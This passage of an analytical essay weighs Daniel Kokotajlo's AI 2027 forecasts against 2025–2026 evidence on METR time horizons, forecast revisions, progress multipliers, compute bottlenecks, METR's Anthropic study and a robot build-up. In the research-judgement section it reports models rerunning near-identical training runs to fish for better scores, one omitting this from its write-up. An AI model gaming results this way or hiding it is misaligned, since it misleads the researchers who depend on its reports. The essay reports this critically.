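Kokotajlo's other reply is that companies could automate AI research even if the objectors are right. Early aeroplanes used energy far less efficiently than birds, but with enough fuel they could carry loads no bird could. Similarly, a company could spend $10 billion training inefficient AI to do AI research, and the automated researchers could then find whatever was missing. In 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he adds that research offers plenty of data, because companies can record thousands of employees at work, run hundreds of thousands of AI agents, and see which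 ideas produce better AI.

This is the better argument, but it assumes that good research is easy to recognise. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's tests of that kind of judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers find it harder to train AI by trial and reward when success is vague or slow to confirm, as it is when choosing a research direction. By November 2026, the evidence for Kokotajlo's reply was much stronger for coding than for the parts of AI research that take judgement.

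### Is growth superexponential?

In July 2026 Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that his team had made the controversial prediction that time horizons would probably grow superexponentially, and that this was happening "as far as we can tell". "Probably" overstates the original forecast, because neither forecaster behind the April 2025 supplement gave superexponential growth more than a 45 per cent chance.

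Time horizons have been growing faster. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its estimates using 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With a doubling time of 89 days, the time horizon at 80 per cent success would grow from GPT-5's 25 minutes to a month by October 2027 instead of January 2030.

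Superexponential growth would produce shorter and shorter doubling times. But a single switch around 2024 from one steady rate to a faster one would look much the same over so short a period. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and reward takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets.

The way METR measures difficulty may also account for some of the speed-up. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On METR's revised scale, GPT-4 was at under 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at an hour in early 2025, so AI crossed this easy stretch in between. That could have made growth in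 those years look faster than it was. But the easy stretch cannot explain the three and a half doublings over the next year, which brought Claude Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours by February 2026.

By then METR was running out of hard tasks. None took longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that took eight hours or more. In March METR (2026) showed how easily the highest estimates could now change. Crediting Opus 4.6 with a perfect score on every task under 15 minutes lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the better scores made the fitted curve steeper. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered it to about 7. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

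The doubling time is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent, but that a systematic error in the completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

METR's November update added much longer tasks. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, describes progress on some abilities as still exponential. The evidence supports a faster trend than the one Kokotajlo quoted in 2025, but it does not show that growth is superexponential. He conceded in July that this was hard to tell because the benchmark was saturated.

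### The forecasts since December 2025

Kokotajlo's later forecasts are easy to misread because they refer to different milestones. An automated coder comes first, then the full automation of AI research, then AGI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | AGI | 2029 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
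| July 2026 | Full automation of AI research | End of 2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

The December figure came with the AI Futures Model, which replaced the model titotal had criticised. Because automated coding was not expected until late 2029, Kokotajlo's date for AGI must have moved beyond the 2029 he gave Rodriguez. His timeline therefore lengthened after the interview and later shortened.

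In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first year with reality in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would reach 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons kept pace with a corrected run of the April 2025 model, but grew at only 66 per cent of the pace shown in the faulty graph the team had publicised.

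By July, newer data had raised the overall figure to about 75 per cent. AI 2027 puts its superhuman coder 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, that milestone would arrive in March 2028, and at 75 per cent in November 2027. The authors graded their own predictions, and averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would already have given 75 per cent in February. A good grade for 2025 is also weak evidence for the scenario's later claims, because AI had not yet automated any research in the 2025 part of the story.

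Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave four main reasons for moving their automated coder forecast about a year and a half earlier. They adopted METR's revised measurements, added new models, and shortened their estimate of the current doubling time, which in Kokotajlo's case fell from 5.5 months to 4. The fourth reason was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, lowered the 80 per cent time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a steady four months per doubling, that change alone makes the forecast about six months earlier.

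In July he also pointed to the AI companies' revenue. He estimated that automating the whole economy would bring in about $40 trillion a year, and thought AGI would arrive when revenue was well below that. A naive extrapolation of Anthropic's growth put its revenue at $10 trillion within two years. He did not expect that, but thought even OpenAI, which was growing more slowly, would reach AGI-level revenue by the early 2030s.

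In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" for forecasting. Nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one is enough. They preferred a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated the current speed-up at 2x and assumed that an automated coder corresponds to 20x. The speed-up minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, it reaches 19 in May 2028. His overall median, from a model that combined three methods, was November 2027.

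This method relies partly on the kind of insider report that he had dismissed a year earlier. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported coding speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The team thought employees probably overestimated the speed-up, but argued that its growth was still informative unless the exaggeration was growing too. METR researcher Kwa (2026) reached a similar conclusion from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produced, estimating that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagreed.

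The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Their main reason was METR's new estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

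They checked the new forecast with several simple extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Several of the extrapolations used Anthropic's own figures or its employees' reports, so their agreement does not independently confirm the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the basis for the estimate that moved Kokotajlo's forecast most.

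## From automated AI research to superintelligence and a robot economy

AI 2027 also depends on what happens after AI takes over AI research. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo gives a definite order of events. Companies first automate AI research, which accelerates it. The automated researchers then make the breakthroughs that current AI lacks. Superintelligence follows, and robots come last. When superintelligence arrives, it exists only inside a few companies, and most people outside them still do their jobs much as they do today.

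The first step assumes that companies apply AI to their own research before other fields, such as law. In 2025 the evidence was mixed. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI 2027, 6 Months Later*, FutureSearch found that only Anthropic was concentrating on coding agents for internal research, while its competitors put consumer products first. The assumption has since become safer, because by October 2026 leading AI companies were openly saying that they were building automated AI researchers (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

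### The progress multiplier

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), another supplement to the scenario, expresses the acceleration as a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster research goes with AI than without it. The multiplier covers only software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capable AI. It excludes gains from buying more chips, and the forecast holds the computing power used for training fixed.

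AI 2027 gives a multiplier for each of four milestones. The superhuman AI researcher follows the superhuman coder. It matches the best human researcher and has the coder's 30-fold advantages in speed and numbers. The superintelligent AI researcher is further above the best human researcher than the best is above the median. If the best researcher is worth four median ones, this AI is worth 16 of the best. Superintelligence has a comparable lead over the best humans in every kind of cognitive work.

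| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Years to next milestone with humans only | Median date | Date in race ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (15% chance of 0) | Mar 2027 (assumed) | Mar 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | Jul 2027 | Aug 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | Nov 2027 | Nov 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | none | Apr 2028 | Dec 2027 |

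A short formula comes close to the results of their simulation. Suppose the multiplier rises from *a* to *b* by the same percentage for each unit of progress. Then work that would take humans *W* years takes

*W* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

calendar years. The first 4 years of human work take nearly five months, the next 19 take three and a half, and the last 95 take about two. About 118 years of research fit into ten months. If the multiplier rose to 25 and then stuck there, the same work would take about five years.

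Kokotajlo and Lifland were very unsure of these inputs. They thought the last step might take humans anywhere from 2.4 years to a million years, and their 80 per cent range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives four months before their median estimate.

### Scarce computing power

The most common objection to such a fast takeoff is that AI researchers learn by running experiments, and experiments need chips. A company that writes code a hundred times faster still has to wait for its experiments to finish.

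Kokotajlo and Lifland accept this, which is why their superhuman coder speeds up coding about a hundredfold but research only fivefold. They think fast coding would help a company use its chips better. The company could concentrate them on the most urgent project (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), lose fewer runs to bugs (1.2 to 2) and test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5). They made a small deduction because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. The combined estimate was 5.8, and they settled on 5.

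When Kokotajlo and Lifland applied the same method to the superhuman AI researcher, they got a multiplier of 417. They thought that was too high and turned to surveys. Six AI safety researchers had estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power, and the median answer was 60 per cent of their normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 per cent for leading companies, whose work needs more computing power, and extrapolated to 22 per cent for a thirtieth of the computing power. Researchers who work 30 times faster have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of their own time, so they make progress 30 × 0.22, or about 7, times faster. Multiplying by 3 for the extra workers and 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, then roughly halving the result for lack of diversity, gives 26. A separate survey of five current and former employees of AI companies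 led to an estimate of 24, but their raw answers ranged from 1.5 to 20.

These are guesses by a handful of people about a situation none of them had seen. The important unknown is how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and experimental computing power matter equally:

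speed of software progress ∝ √(labour × computing power)

With the same chips, doubling the pace of progress takes four times the labour. A superhuman AI researcher supplies 30 × 30 = 900 times the labour, which makes progress 30 times faster, close to the forecast's multiplier of 25. In this model, more labour always speeds up progress. But if a tenth of research time goes on experiments that nobody can shrink, skip or run in parallel, progress can never be more than ten times faster, however good the researchers are. Multipliers of 250 and 2,000 would then be impossible.

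### Research judgement

Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI can work around the shortage of chips by choosing experiments better, a skill AI researchers call research taste. They expect AI to acquire this skill later than coding, because research ideas are harder to check than code. They therefore expect human scientists to still be directing the work when the superhuman coder arrives.

They gave a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder would already have the missing skills, and a 25 per cent chance that new training tasks could close the gap in two years of human work. The other 60 per cent covered gaps of about five years, where the training would need far more computing power or someone would first have to solve a scientific problem. At five times normal speed, a five-year gap takes a year at most, so a lag in judgement delays their takeoff by months unless it lasts much longer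 than they expect or the fivefold speed-up doesn't happen.

The later milestones also require judgement far beyond any human's. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, including a factor of 3.25 from better choice of experiments. From this they inferred that skill has no ceiling near the human level, and that perfect choice of experiments could make research at least 1,000 times faster. Although the survey is reasonable evidence that talent matters, it is very weak evidence that choosing experiments perfectly would speed up research that much.

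Owen and Bye, of the research group Epoch AI, tested whether current models could develop a useful research idea and carry it out. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for a new technique for improving a language model after its initial training, and gave each model 3,000 hours on AI training chips. They measured the results against a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

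GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and was apparently copied from older techniques. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention its repeats. Researchers would have to check all such work by hand, which would use up some of the time AI is supposed to save.

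This was a single problem, and the comparison was hard for the models because a published method is one of the few human ideas that worked. But newer models that Owen and Bye tested, which had probably seen the paper in training, also fell short of the original result, so carrying out a known idea was difficult too. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on tasks drawn from its work.

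### The evidence from inside Anthropic

AI can still greatly speed up research while people supply the judgement, and METR's study of Anthropic suggests that it already does. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

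The public evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had contributed in late 2025.

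Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and said it wanted to remove confidential details that could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had affected its findings, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is the most direct answer to the objection about scarce chips, but outsiders cannot check it.

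Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may instead explain Anthropic's acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024 and was still running in November 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out that OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced these models. Anthropic showed no such jump then but had a similar one in late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had likewise attributed the industry's acceleration to reasoning models. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should now hold steady at its new, faster pace. If AI is driving the acceleration, the pace should keep rising, and other companies that use AI as heavily should speed up too.

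Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates at face value and calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times faster, five months ahead of AI 2027. METR's benchmark figure gives the same result, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. The same calculation with the low and high ends of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.6, so the lead over the scenario is quite uncertain.

The 1.7 also differs from the original progress multiplier because it covers gains from chips as well as software. If each supplied about half of progress, as Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed, software research was going about 2.4 times faster, roughly half of what they expected from a superhuman coder. The speedup was still a surprise, because in December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had pushed back its forecast for full coding automation by three to five years, in significant part because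 the project had come to expect less help from AI before that point.

Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger boost to individual researchers. Software would have to improve two to three times faster, which takes four to nine times the labour if chips matter as much as people. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, so she estimates a boost of about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported twelve times. The two figures are close, but hers depends on weighting labour and chips equally, and theirs depends on the kind of self-report that programmers got wrong in METR's 2025 trial.

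### Building robots at wartime speed

Kokotajlo expects superintelligent AI to want robots whatever its goals, and its owners to want them for money and military power. At first, he says, AI companies would hire millions of people to work in special economic zones. A superintelligence could watch an unskilled worker through a phone and explain where each part goes. The companies would also buy or partner with car factories, since cars and robots need similar parts and materials. They would build humanoids, mining robots, construction robots, vehicles and machine tools, and use them to build more factories.

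Kokotajlo thinks controlling the robots would be the easy part, because a superintelligence would by definition learn a physical task with as little practice as a person needs. Manufacturing enough of them would take longer. To estimate how long, he starts with wartime production. In the Second World War, American car factories switched to making bombers and other planes, and output rose by orders of magnitude. Ukraine now makes several million drones a year, up from what he guesses was a few hundred at the start of the war. Even without a war, the computing power AI companies use for training has grown about threefold a year.

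His team then guessed that superintelligent managers could transform an economy about five times faster than people did in wartime. Kokotajlo argues that the best managers are far better than merely good ones, so human ability cannot be near a limit. He cites Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX has moved several times faster than its rivals. If Musk can build up industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. That would make it at least four times as fast as the other industrialists, and the team guessed five.

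SpaceX shows that one company can far outperform its competitors. But SpaceX could recruit unusually good engineers and buy from existing suppliers, whereas a whole economy cannot outpace its own suppliers. Better management also helps only with delays that management causes. If a fifth of the build-up time goes on things management cannot speed up, such as chemical processes or shipping, doing everything else five times faster makes the whole build-up only 2.8 times faster.

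Kokotajlo uses biology to set an upper bound on how fast a robot economy could grow. Grass doubles every few weeks and algae every few hours, so he argues that physics must allow a robot economy to do the same. Doubling every three weeks would multiply it more than 100,000-fold in a year. He doesn't expect such speeds at first, and concedes that algae may double so quickly only because they are small. Grass proves that fast self-replication is possible, but it doesn't show how soon anyone could design machines that copy themselves, since grass doesn't have to make computer chips or motors.

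### Regulation, incentives and slow adoption

Rodriguez doubts that people would put so much into robots just because they could. Companies today don't do everything physically possible to get more computing power, she says, because it isn't their top priority or isn't worth the cost. When she asks how much lobbyists, regulation and slow adoption would delay things, Kokotajlo answers: "Enormously. That's why it takes a whole year in AI 2027."

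He argues that the wartime economies faced the same obstacles and overcame them, so his starting estimate already accounts for them. He thinks anyone who disagrees should name a specific bottleneck that even superintelligence could not get around. People had suggested scarce minerals, and he had looked into some. He couldn't remember the details, but said that none came close to changing his conclusion.

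The reply works for shortages of parts and skills. It is much weaker for regulation and politics. Even a brilliant factory manager would not shorten a court case or an election campaign, and governments at war override rules they enforce in peacetime, which most of the public accepts. Using wartime as the base rate therefore assumes the commitment that Rodriguez was questioning. Kokotajlo's examples are also cases where production did expand enormously, and the factories were making aircraft and drones that people already knew how to build.

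Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the broader case for slow adoption in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a technology spreads only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can adapt to it, however fast inventors improve it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Kokotajlo's plan avoids part of this problem because AI companies would build new factories in special zones instead of waiting for old firms to change. The AI companies would still need land, electricity and a government willing to create the zones.

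### Model theft and the race with China

Kokotajlo expects wartime urgency mainly because the United States and China are competing. He argues that if only one of them builds a self-replicating robot industry, the other will lose wars. He compares this to a rival's nuclear programme, but with no strong norm against using the weapon. He expects leaders who don't see the danger themselves to hear about it from their superintelligent advisers.

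The race is close in AI 2027 partly because China steals an American model. Kokotajlo calls such a theft "quite plausible" and says basically every expert he has talked to agrees. Some security staff at AI companies told him that China had probably already penetrated their systems and could take what it really wanted. He acknowledges that his team didn't survey the companies. Security staff are well placed to know, but listeners can't tell how many he spoke to or how he chose them.

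His other argument, which is easier to check, is that companies could restrict who handles the model weights and stop researchers from talking across teams, but largely choose not to because it would slow them down. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues still thought China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and "maybe even" the weights.

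Kokotajlo's war games suggest that a close race doesn't have to lead to a robot build-up. He says that in probably a majority of them there was strong demand for a deal to limit AI, but neither side trusted the other not to run a secret data centre. Reliable inspection could remove much of the military pressure. Even then, he expects competition for profit to push companies towards robots unless international regulation holds them back.
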